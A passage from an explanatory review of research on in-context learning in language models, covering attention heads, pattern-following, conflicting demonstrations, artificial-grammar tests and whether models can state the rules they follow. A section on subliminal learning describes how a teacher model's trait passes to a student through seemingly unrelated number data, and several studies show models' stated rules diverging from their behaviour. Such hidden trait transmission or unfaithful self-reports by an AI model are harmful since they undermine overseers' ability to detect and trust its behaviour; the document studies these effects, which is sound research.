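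Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average across tasks, then tested the models on prompts with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads did much more harm than disabling induction heads. Some heads scored highly as both types, so they repeated the test, leaving those heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

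Yin and Steinhardt's results differ from the 2022 paper's partly because the two papers measure different things. The 2022 paper defined in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy after a few demonstrations. The two mechanisms may also be related, since many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. All twelve models date from 2023 or before, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head could be different in current models.

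Either mechanism could help a model follow a rule that nobody intended. An induction head repeats whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt, whether or not the repetition is meaningful. A function vector represents a task as a list of numbers, so a model can perform the task without putting it into words.

### Continuing a pattern or doing the task

Wen, Wu and colleagues found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026) that the prior in the Bayesian account can change abruptly during training. They tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo3, an open model whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. In each of the eight tasks below, the prompt contained correct demonstrations whose answers also formed a simple sequence, followed by a question whose correct answer broke the sequence.

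| Task | Demonstrations | Test question | Answer that continues the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answers rising by 1 | 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Arithmetic, answers rising by 2 | 32 | 68 − 62 | 66 | 6 |
| Number words, answers rising by 1 | 10 | six minus five | eleven | one |
| Letters of words, answers in alphabetical order | 10 | third letter of BLANK | K | A |
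| Algebra, answer always 83 | 4 | 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Counting the letter r, answer always 2 | 4 | "nontool" | 2 | 0 |
| Tracing code, answer always 10 | 8 | 22 + 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Logic, answer always "true" | 64 | a false inference | true | false |

On the arithmetic task with answers rising by one, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Given the same prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model more often continued the pattern instead of doing the task, and its letter-counting score stayed near 0% throughout training. Wen and colleagues found similar swings in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, another open model.

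The formula suggests one reason why smaller models might do worse. A model that is bad at arithmetic gives the correct answers a low probability, which makes "do the sum" a poor explanation of the demonstrations. If arithmetic gave each correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the counting pattern gave it 0.99, six demonstrations would be enough to outweigh a prior of 50 to 1 in favour of arithmetic. Poor arithmetic can't easily explain the sudden swings, however, because accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, including mathematical word problems, stayed stable over the same period of training.

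Wen and colleagues also checked some other explanations. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers, and a single further training step made almost no difference. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. They favour the explanation that general methods compete with simpler ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data affect which the model uses. When they continued training one checkpoint on data selected to encourage either pattern-matching or doing the task, its behaviour on the rising-by-one test became more stable in the chosen direction. This makes it credible that the data have an effect, but it doesn't directly show competition inside the network.

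The same checkpoint could do the task on one dataset and follow the pattern on another, although results on different datasets were more closely related in the larger models. Wen and colleagues also gave models about 90 facts about Adolf Hitler in question-and-answer form, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter model identified him about 90% of the time, but it was less reliable at using that inference to answer other questions. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, still swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

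These tests compared the probabilities of short answers from models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so a finished assistant that reasons before answering may do much better. But some differences between checkpoints remained after later training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, and trained both on mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%, although the second had been trained on more text.

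### When one demonstration disagrees

In Wen's patterned prompts, every demonstration fits both rules. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (March 2026), Jiao, Wang and Hu studied prompts in which one demonstration contradicts the others. In one task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which. The prompt might include 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, which all suggest addition, but also 7 ? 2 = 5. In a second task, the model learns what invented words mean, and one demonstration gives a word the wrong colour.

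The ideal learner would have little trouble with this. Suppose it considers the operators equally likely at the start and expects one demonstration in ten to be wrong. After seeing three demonstrations for addition and one for subtraction, it would favour addition by at least 81 to 1.

The real models did much worse. Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and let them reason before answering. A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 points in the operator task. Accuracy still suffered when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. The size of the drop also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, although every demonstration provided equal evidence.

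The models could follow a rule shown in only one demonstration, rather than simply answering at random. Among the operator questions that Qwen3-4B got right with clean demonstrations and wrong with a corrupted one, 81% of the wrong answers followed the corrupted operator. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B was 71%.

Jiao and colleagues investigated where this happens by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state at a given layer, to detect a particular operator. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both the correct operator and the wrong one, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, the researchers also applied the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word. Both operators had low probabilities until the late layers, where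 the two probabilities rose together. In one printed example with clean demonstrations, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 at the last layer shown, and the wrong one had zero. With one corrupted demonstration, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the earlier layers and that the model resolves it, sometimes wrongly, in the later ones. They looked for attention heads responsible for each stage. In the early and middle layers, they found "vulnerability heads", which attend strongly to particular positions and whose output changes greatly when the demonstration there is corrupted. In the late layers, they found "susceptible heads", whose support for the correct rule over the corrupted one drops most when the conflict appears.

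Disabling some of these heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts, while disabling random heads reduced it, so these heads seem to contribute to the errors. The effect was fairly small, however, and most of the failure remains unexplained. The largest relative improvement was 11.1%, in Llama-3.2-3B, and no setting improved Qwen3-4B by more than about 2%. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, so the late stage may be more general than the early one.

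### Whether models learn from their errors

Another account compares in-context learning with ordinary training. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and larger errors usually lead to larger adjustments. Some researchers think reading a prompt has a similar effect, even though the stored weights stay the same.

*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) tested this with an effect from research on human language. People who have just read "A girl bought a guy a coffee" are more likely to use the same structure next, rather than "bought a coffee for a guy". The effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb. Psychologists explain this as learning from error, in which a less expected sentence produces a larger correction.

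Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 pairs of sentences with no words in common and measured how the first sentence affected the probability of each structure in the second. All the models tended to repeat structures. In GPT-2, the effect's strength did not depend on how unusual the structure was. Llama 2 showed the expected relation between the two, but not consistently, and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters showed it most clearly when the recipient was a pronoun. These models are now old, and the researchers only predicted that larger ones would show a stronger effect.

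The result fits learning from error, but it doesn't rule out the Bayesian account, in which surprising evidence also has more effect. In the message sorter, for example, an expected demonstration shifts the odds by 1.1 and a counterexample by 90.

A more mathematical argument comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. Let $A(C,x)$ be the output of an attention layer when the model reads input $x$ after context $C$, and let $A(x)$ be its output without the context. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. Removing the context and changing the weights by

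$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x)-A(x)]\,A(x)^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

gives exactly the same result, because $(W+\Delta W)A(x) = W A(C,x)$. The context therefore has the same effect as a particular change to the weights. The model never makes that change, and a different input would require a different one.

As the context grows token by token, these imaginary changes form a sequence that can be written as steps of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way, so this alone is not evidence that the model is reducing its errors on the task. They also report two stronger results, though neither involves a language model trained on ordinary text. With simplified attention and specially chosen weights, the change is exactly one step of gradient descent on the errors in the demonstrations. In a transformer trained on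 linear regression (fitting a straight-line relation to numbers), the imaginary changes resembled those produced by real training on the same examples.

Zhou and colleagues attribute a similar objection to Shen, Mishra and Khashabi. Many demonstrations of gradient descent in transformers use models trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models learn to predict text. When Shen and colleagues examined real language models, they found differences between in-context learning and gradient descent and left the question open.

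The accounts partly answer different questions, so more than one could be true. For example, a network could approximate Bayesian inference using attention heads whose effect resembles a weight change. However, the accounts can differ in what they predict when the demonstrations are reordered. Order doesn't change the result of the simple Bayesian formula, but it usually affects gradient descent that updates after each example. Real models do respond to order, which is evidence against the simple formula. It is weaker evidence for gradient descent, because a Bayesian learner could also have learned from its training text that recent lines better predict what comes next.

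## Artificial grammar experiments on language models

The models in the experiments on in-context learning had already learned many of the tasks, such as arithmetic or giving the opposite of a word, during training. An invented grammar is a stricter test of what a model can learn from the prompt, because the grammar's rules appear nowhere else. It also lets researchers compare models with people, although people judge new strings from memory while a model still has every example in its prompt.

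### Fifteen strings and a yes-or-no question

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) adapted Fallshore and Schooler's experiment for nine language models. It used 100 randomly generated grammars similar in structure to the one the students had learned in 1993. Each prompt listed 15 strings from one grammar, and the model had to judge whether another string followed the same rules. Each grammar had 44 test strings, half of them grammatical, which made 4,400 problems in all. Each ungrammatical string was a grammatical one with one letter changed.

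One version of the prompt told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the other told it to reason first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the eight models that could answer both ways. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
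| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23.1 percentage points when it reasoned before answering. Six other models also did worse with reasoning, though the smaller Llama models were not far above chance either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with it. Without reasoning, GPT-4o was unusually accurate, while most of the other models scored about as well as people usually do.

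GPT-4o's accuracy dropped about as much when Liu and colleagues made its choice of words more random. It also dropped with simpler grammars, from 88.6% to 76.6% with five states instead of six, and from 83.7% to 66.5% with four. With three states, the task was so easy that GPT-4o scored 100% either way.

The paper's largest figure, a drop of 36.3 points, needs more caution because it compares two different models. On a sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o's immediate answers were 94.0% correct, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap combines the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the models. A better comparison uses GPT-4o for both conditions. On 440 problems from ten of the grammars, it scored 94.0% when it answered immediately and 62.5%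 when it reasoned first, a drop of 31.5 points.

The results resemble Fallshore and Schooler's, in which writing down the rules lowered students' scores. But the students wrote their rules once, before the test, whereas the models reasoned about each string separately. The cause may also be different. In one printed example, GPT-4o had to judge DGBDQC, which is grammatical. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, though several had five or six, and then rejected DGBDQC for having only six. This is a mistake in reading the prompt, and explaining it doesn't require a conflict between knowledge the model can express and knowledge it can't.

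In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning pushed a model towards a rule that only partly works. The models sorted ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each answer, and went through the list up to 15 times. One feature, such as being made in Norway, matched the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so a model could classify all ten correctly by matching each plate to the earlier feedback. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it needed an average of 2.9 passes to classify all ten correctly. When it reasoned first, it needed an average of 12.5 and often never succeeded, levelling off at about eight correct, the score it would get by continuing to apply the partial rule. Telling it firmly to match the number plates removed the disadvantage of reasoning.

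All these models date from 2024. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested mostly 2025 models to see whether reasoning also weakens associations between words, as it should if it disrupts the use of statistical associations in general. They asked models to pair words with social groups and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. Reasoning also had no comparable effect on non-social words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to appear near words for bad things. These associations come from training, not from a prompt, but the results are evidence against a general rule that reasoning suppresses whatever a model has absorbed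 from statistics.

### Whether letter fragments would be enough

A model could score well using letter pairs alone, as people could in Perruchet and Pacteau's experiments, because changing a single letter often creates an illegal pair. In the grammar that Fallshore and Schooler used, for example, twelve strings differ from TXS by one letter, and all of them are ungrammatical. Eight begin or end with a letter that the grammar doesn't allow there, or contain a pair that it never produces. The same checks rule out 16 of the 20 strings that differ from PTVPS by one letter. A judge who rejected only the strings that failed these checks would be right about 83% of the time on an equal mix of TXS and its variants, and 90% of the time on an equal mix of PTVPS and its variants.

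Fragments are probably even more useful in Liu and colleagues' grammars. Fallshore and Schooler's grammar has ten arrows but only five letters, so the same letter can lead to different states. If every arrow had its own letter, each letter would identify the current state, and the legal pairs, first letters and last letters would define the grammar. Liu and colleagues drew their letters at random from the whole alphabet, so fewer arrows share a letter. In the example GPT-4o got wrong, all five pairs of adjacent letters in DGBDQC occur in the 15 strings it was given.

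GPT-4o could therefore have scored 87.5% by learning only fragments, and the experiment, unlike Knowlton and Squire's, had no test strings that would distinguish learning fragments from learning rules. This matters less for reliability than for psychology, because a model that follows an unintended rule about adjacent letters can cause errors even if it has learned nothing more abstract.

When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason about letter pairs, it scored 68.4% on a sample of 440 problems. They compare this with 64.4% for ordinary reasoning and 87.5% for immediate answers, but those two figures come from the full set of problems. On the 440-problem sample, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with ordinary reasoning and 94.0% with immediate answers, so the hint helped by about six points but still left accuracy far below that of immediate answers. GPT-4o may have chosen a reasonable method and carried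 it out badly.

One possible reason is that language models don't receive text letter by letter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found that random strings of lower-case letters averaged 1.9 characters per token across several models' vocabularies. A letter pair can therefore fall within one token or be split across two. To check every pair, a model has to work out how its input is spelled.

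### What models said when asked afterwards

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask the models which rules they had followed in their immediate answers. Ma and Xu asked GPT-4o and o3-mini that question after each of three experiments. They ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at its lowest reasoning setting.

In the first experiment, the models read 13 short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka", so that "mawg" became "mawgka", while each of the others had its own ending. Five nouns took "-ka" in one version of the experiment and three did in the other. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns. No answer was strictly correct, so Ma and Xu measured how often each model extended "-ka" to a new noun. They compared the results with those from an earlier experiment on people.

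| | Five nouns take "-ka" | Three nouns take "-ka" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals in the text ending in "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults' use of "-ka" | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children's use of "-ka" | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini's use of "-ka" | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o's use of "-ka" | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Like the adults, o3-mini used "-ka" about as often as it appeared in the text. GPT-4o used it less, and almost never when most nouns were exceptions. Its sensitivity to the number of regular nouns looks more like the children's behaviour, though it never used "-ka" on every new noun in a run.

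Ma and Xu then asked each model how it had chosen its answers and what patterns it had noticed. In the version with five regular nouns, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs, compared with 7 in the other version. GPT-4o recognised some regular pattern in 6 and 2 runs respectively, but it never correctly identified the ending, and some runs listed both "-ka" and "-po" as regular. Even so, GPT-4o had put "-ka" on about two-fifths of the new nouns in the first version.

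The experiment doesn't quite establish a covert rule, though the result looks like one. These figures count whole runs, including runs in which GPT-4o hardly used "-ka", so they are not a report rate. Ma and Xu also didn't test a matched prompt with the pattern broken. The 15 runs are not equivalent to 15 people, because Ma and Xu ran each of three paragraph orderings five times and set GPT-4o to choose its most probable words, which makes repeated runs very similar.

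The second experiment used sentences made of two phrases, each with a short marker word followed by a longer word. In "alt deech erd hift", for instance, "alt" belongs with "deech" and "erd" with "hift". After reading 24 such sentences, the models judged 96 new ones, half of them ungrammatical. Some ungrammatical sentences had words in the wrong order or two words of the same type together. Others had the right order but the wrong pairings, such as "alt hift erd deech".

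People had quickly learned the order but found the pairings difficult. In the version where marker words occurred most often, people accepted an average of 5.3 of the six sentences with wrong pairings in the first round of testing and 1.6 in the last. Neither model improved from one round to the next. GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the grammatical sentences, and o3-mini accepted almost none. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, so o3-mini was still right about half the time.

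The two models gave different explanations for their answers. Many o3-mini runs reported a policy of rejecting anything that did not exactly match an example, and had in fact done so. When Ma and Xu asked for corrections to ungrammatical sentences, o3-mini got nearly all of them right by looking up the original examples, which people could not do. GPT-4o identified the two types of word and part of the ordering rule, but not which markers went with which words. It could correct mistakes in order but not in pairing.

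Ma and Xu take this as a sign that GPT-4o's judgements had the same gap as its explanations, but the judgements are hard to explain that way. If GPT-4o had learned only the order, the ungrammatical "alt hift erd deech" would have looked just as good as "alt deech erd hift", and it should have accepted some ungrammatical sentences as well as some grammatical ones. Ma and Xu report that it never accepted an ungrammatical sentence. It may have recognised familiar pairs such as "alt deech" and rejected sentences without them, in which case the pairings affected its answers even though it could not state them. A test with a matched prompt could check this directly.

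In the third experiment, the models judged 120 strings from Alamia and colleagues' two grammars and were told after each answer whether it was correct. Both models improved with practice and did better on the easier grammar, as people had. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than o3-mini. The models then answered seven questions about the letters, such as which ones tend to follow X, and again did better on the easier grammar. Ma and Xu call this a test of implicit knowledge, but a model could answer the questions by consulting the strings and feedback still in its context. Each incorrect string also differed from a correct one by a single letter, so recognizing fragments might again have been enough to judge the strings.

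### Learning from strings without instructions

In all the experiments above, the prompt told the model that there was something to judge or complete. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead used prompts with no instructions, only strings from an invented grammar separated by semicolons. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to new grammatical strings and to strings that broke the grammar by a single edit. Because the prompts did not mention rules, this is the closest of these experiments to learning without any intention to learn.

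The grammars were more complicated than Reber's. Short groups of digits, such as 31 or 123, combined into larger groups, which combined again in several possible orders. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen grammatical string than to a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the grammatical string always gets the higher probability.

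Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. With at most 32 example strings in the prompt, the Qwen2.5 models averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models 0.59. Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B, so a newer or larger model was not always better.

The researchers also fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on the strings to change its weights. With enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Fine-tuning generally worked better than putting the same number of strings in a prompt, although a few models did nearly as well from the prompt alone. When Ghosh and colleagues altered the grammar between learning and testing, the two methods did about equally well, with good results only for the least altered grammar.

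In-context learning also depended heavily on which tokens made up the strings. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same and replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that models rarely see in training. The rare tokens gave the worst in-context results, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the change. How readily a model learns a pattern from its prompt therefore depends on the symbols used as well as the pattern's complexity. A test that finds no effect with one set of symbols is weak evidence that the same model would ignore the same pattern in ordinary text.

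### A memory benchmark that often states the rule

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier parts of a conversation change what a model does later without a reminder. Of the 17 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score at 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B at 64.1% and GPT-5 at 63.0%. The overall score combines three very different kinds of test, so it does not by itself show a limit on how well models absorb unstated rules.

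A hundred of the 300 items test what Qin and colleagues call procedural memory. Each gives the model a rule, such as a new operation defined as $a \mathbin{\Omega} b = 2a + b^2$, with one to three examples. The model has to apply the rule after up to 15 exchanges of misleading material. Because it never has to infer the rule, these items test whether it keeps following an instruction. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 76.7%.

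Another hundred items test something closer to learning an unstated rule. In one design, a tool fails whenever the user asks to "run diagnostics" but works for a different request. After two unrelated exchanges, the user asks for diagnostics again, and the model should choose another tool or give a warning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7% on this kind of item and Claude Opus 4.1 only 41.7%, so following a stated rule well did not guarantee learning from repeated failures. Models were also much better at adopting a preference than at stopping a behavior. They learned to prefer a particular directory 72% of the time but to avoid jargon only 4% of the time.

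The remaining items measure priming, the effect of an earlier theme on later writing. A model reads either a vivid passage, such as one about a deep-sea expedition, or a neutral one, and then performs a creative task such as naming a piece of software. The neutral passage is similar to the matched prompt used to measure influence. Another model rates how strongly the theme carries over, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers. All 17 models scored between 42 and 52.

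Averaging those ratings with the accuracy figures lowers the leading models' totals. Without the priming scores, DeepSeek-R1 would average 73.0% and GPT-5 69.7%. A higher priming score isn't clearly better, since models with stronger priming broke more of the task's constraints. Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students scored 100% on everything, including the priming items, which makes the human comparison hard to interpret.

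### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the experiments on grammars and implicit memory date from 2025. SyntaxBench includes several models from 2026, but it tests how well they handle letters, not whether they can infer a grammar. Its prompts state each task, such as counting the letters in a string or deciding whether it reads the same backwards.

Reasoning did not have a consistent effect. With four demonstrations, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma 4 31B performed about equally well either way on the easier tasks. This is some evidence that reasoning can still hurt on simple judgements about strings, but Qwen's loss is far smaller than GPT-4o's in the grammar experiment.

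Models also remained unreliable at some skills needed to compare strings. Larni and colleagues asked models for the smallest number of single-letter changes that would turn one string into another. GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, was right 89% of the time with four demonstrations, while no other model exceeded 43%. A model that struggles with this task might also struggle to explain why a test string resembles the examples, even if the resemblance affects its answer. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

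### What fine-tuning can absorb

Fine-tuning can also transmit patterns that a reader would probably not notice. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, one model acquires a trait of another by training on text that seems unrelated to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some experiments, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

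Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that may explain this. As summarised in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), if the teacher and student share the same starting weights, a sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

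The theorem concerns changes to weights, and a prompt doesn't change any, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that pasting the same number sequences into a prompt would give a model a favourite animal. Prompts might still have hidden effects of this sort. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) describes a "subliminal-prompting channel" in a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. But the evidence from fine-tuning can't show how strong such an effect would be, and it shouldn't be counted as evidence of in-context learning.

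Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all the weights. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

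The system prompt also affected how often the trait appeared. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed that prompt. A test without the training prompt could therefore easily miss the trait.

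Egan and colleagues, by contrast, regard subliminal learning as a general phenomenon. They cite the theorem and report transfer of animal preferences on seven new tasks, though they too used Qwen2.5-7B. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem guarantees that the student's weights move in the teacher's direction, but not that they move far enough to change its answers about animals. Egan and colleagues themselves note reports that the effect can vanish when the system prompt changes.

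Nief and colleagues' explanation is also untested on some of the models where the effect has been most reliable. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA is responsible. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano and replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences that the teacher had paraphrased. Two of the five traits transferred strongly, two transferred weakly, and one did not transfer detectably.

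Other work supports a real mechanism behind the effect, even if the effect is sensitive to the set-up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the students' training data almost eliminated the transfer. The researchers also added the direction to a model that had received no instruction about the trait, and students trained on that model's output acquired the trait.

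The student may acquire something closer to a preoccupation with a subject than a preference for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) reported that 53 of 56 students trained only on number sequences had begun to represent unrelated images as more similar to the teacher's subject. For the two subjects tested, owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about the same whether the teacher loved the subject, hated it or merely thought about it. The experiment measured the students' internal representations, so it doesn't show how far their behaviour changed.

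## Whether models can state the rules they follow

When Ma and Xu asked GPT-4o how it had formed its plurals, it never correctly named the ending it had often used. Researchers can look for this gap between using a rule and stating it by asking the model for the rule, or by checking whether its chain of thought mentions the rule unprompted as it solves the task.

### Asking for the rule

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early test of models that are now obsolete. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, was built from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains a digit" or "starts with the word 'lizard'". In the main experiment, each prompt listed 64 short strings labelled "True" or "False", and the model had to label a new string. A separate prompt gave the same kind of labelled strings and asked for the rule. Half the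 labelled strings contained deliberate complications, such as a misspelt or capitalised word, to exclude near-equivalents of the intended rule.

Asking a model to explain a rule it doesn't follow is of little use, so Sherburn and colleagues compared the models on the three rules that each model applied most accurately. The table gives the percentage correct. The altered strings contained a kind of complication that the demonstrations did not.

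| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 applied its best rules almost as accurately as GPT-4 but could rarely state them. It did no better than guessing even when it only had to choose between a correct statement and an incorrect one. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models' best rules were not necessarily the same. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

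Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled both ordinary and altered strings more than 90% correctly for ten rules. In 200 attempts, it did not state any of the rules correctly. After training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly, and its accuracy in stating the rule exceeded 15% for only one. Its prompts contained 32 demonstrations, from which it could in principle have worked out the rule. A model can therefore label reliably by a rule but be unable to state it, even with examples in the prompt.

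The rules GPT-4 stated closely matched its labels in a Brown University study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025). The study borrowed a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". The learner labels small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, and sees the correct labels after each set. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 concern only an object's own features (for example, "blue or small"), and the other 78 also involve the rest of the set (for example, "same shape as a yellow object").

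In one experiment GPT-4 only labelled the objects, while in another it wrote down the rule it had inferred before labelling them. The accuracy figures below cover the last quarter of the objects, when learners had seen the most evidence.

| | Rules about an object's own features | Rules involving the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4's accuracy, labels only | 98.7% | 73.7% |
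| GPT-4's accuracy, rule first | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4's labels that agreed with its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample of 16 rules) |
| Final stated rules equivalent to the true rule | 44.1% | 0% |

The last two rows measure different things. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4's final answer was "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels it had seen. That answer is wrong, but it could still accurately describe how GPT-4 was labelling. A report rate concerns the rule a model follows, so the agreement figures are the relevant ones here.

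Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels and its stated rules probably came from a common representation. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 applied the rule it had just written, since it wrote the rule before the labels. High agreement between the two would then show that GPT-4 can follow its own written rule, but not that it can report what drives its labels when it writes nothing down.

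The accuracy figures give some support to this reading. If GPT-4 had been using the stated rule all along, writing it down should not have lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. Fallshore and Schooler's students also did worse after writing out what they had learned. But GPT-4 went through each list of objects only once under each prompt, so the drop is weak evidence at best.

People may be no better at stating their rules. Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues, who originally ran the task, asked participants to describe the rules they used. According to Loo and colleagues, the descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying.

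Even a newer model may not follow the rule it states. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked models that can process images how much of an object must be a certain colour before the colour word applies. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that red covered 10–15% of an object and gave 75% as the threshold. It often then contradicted its own rule. Across the models, agreement with the stated rules was nearly perfect for objects with none or all of the colour, and worst when the colour covered between 20% and 50%. The models applied colour words well below their stated thresholds, so they were not just misjudging borderline cases. However, no demonstrations had taught them these thresholds, so the result concerns habits from training.

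In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on rules that the models had to learn from demonstrations in a text adventure. In one task, the model had to work out from records of earlier adventures which weapon would defeat a guardian. For example, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and its role might determine the weapon's colour. The records always contained enough information to infer the rule, along with some irrelevant episodes.

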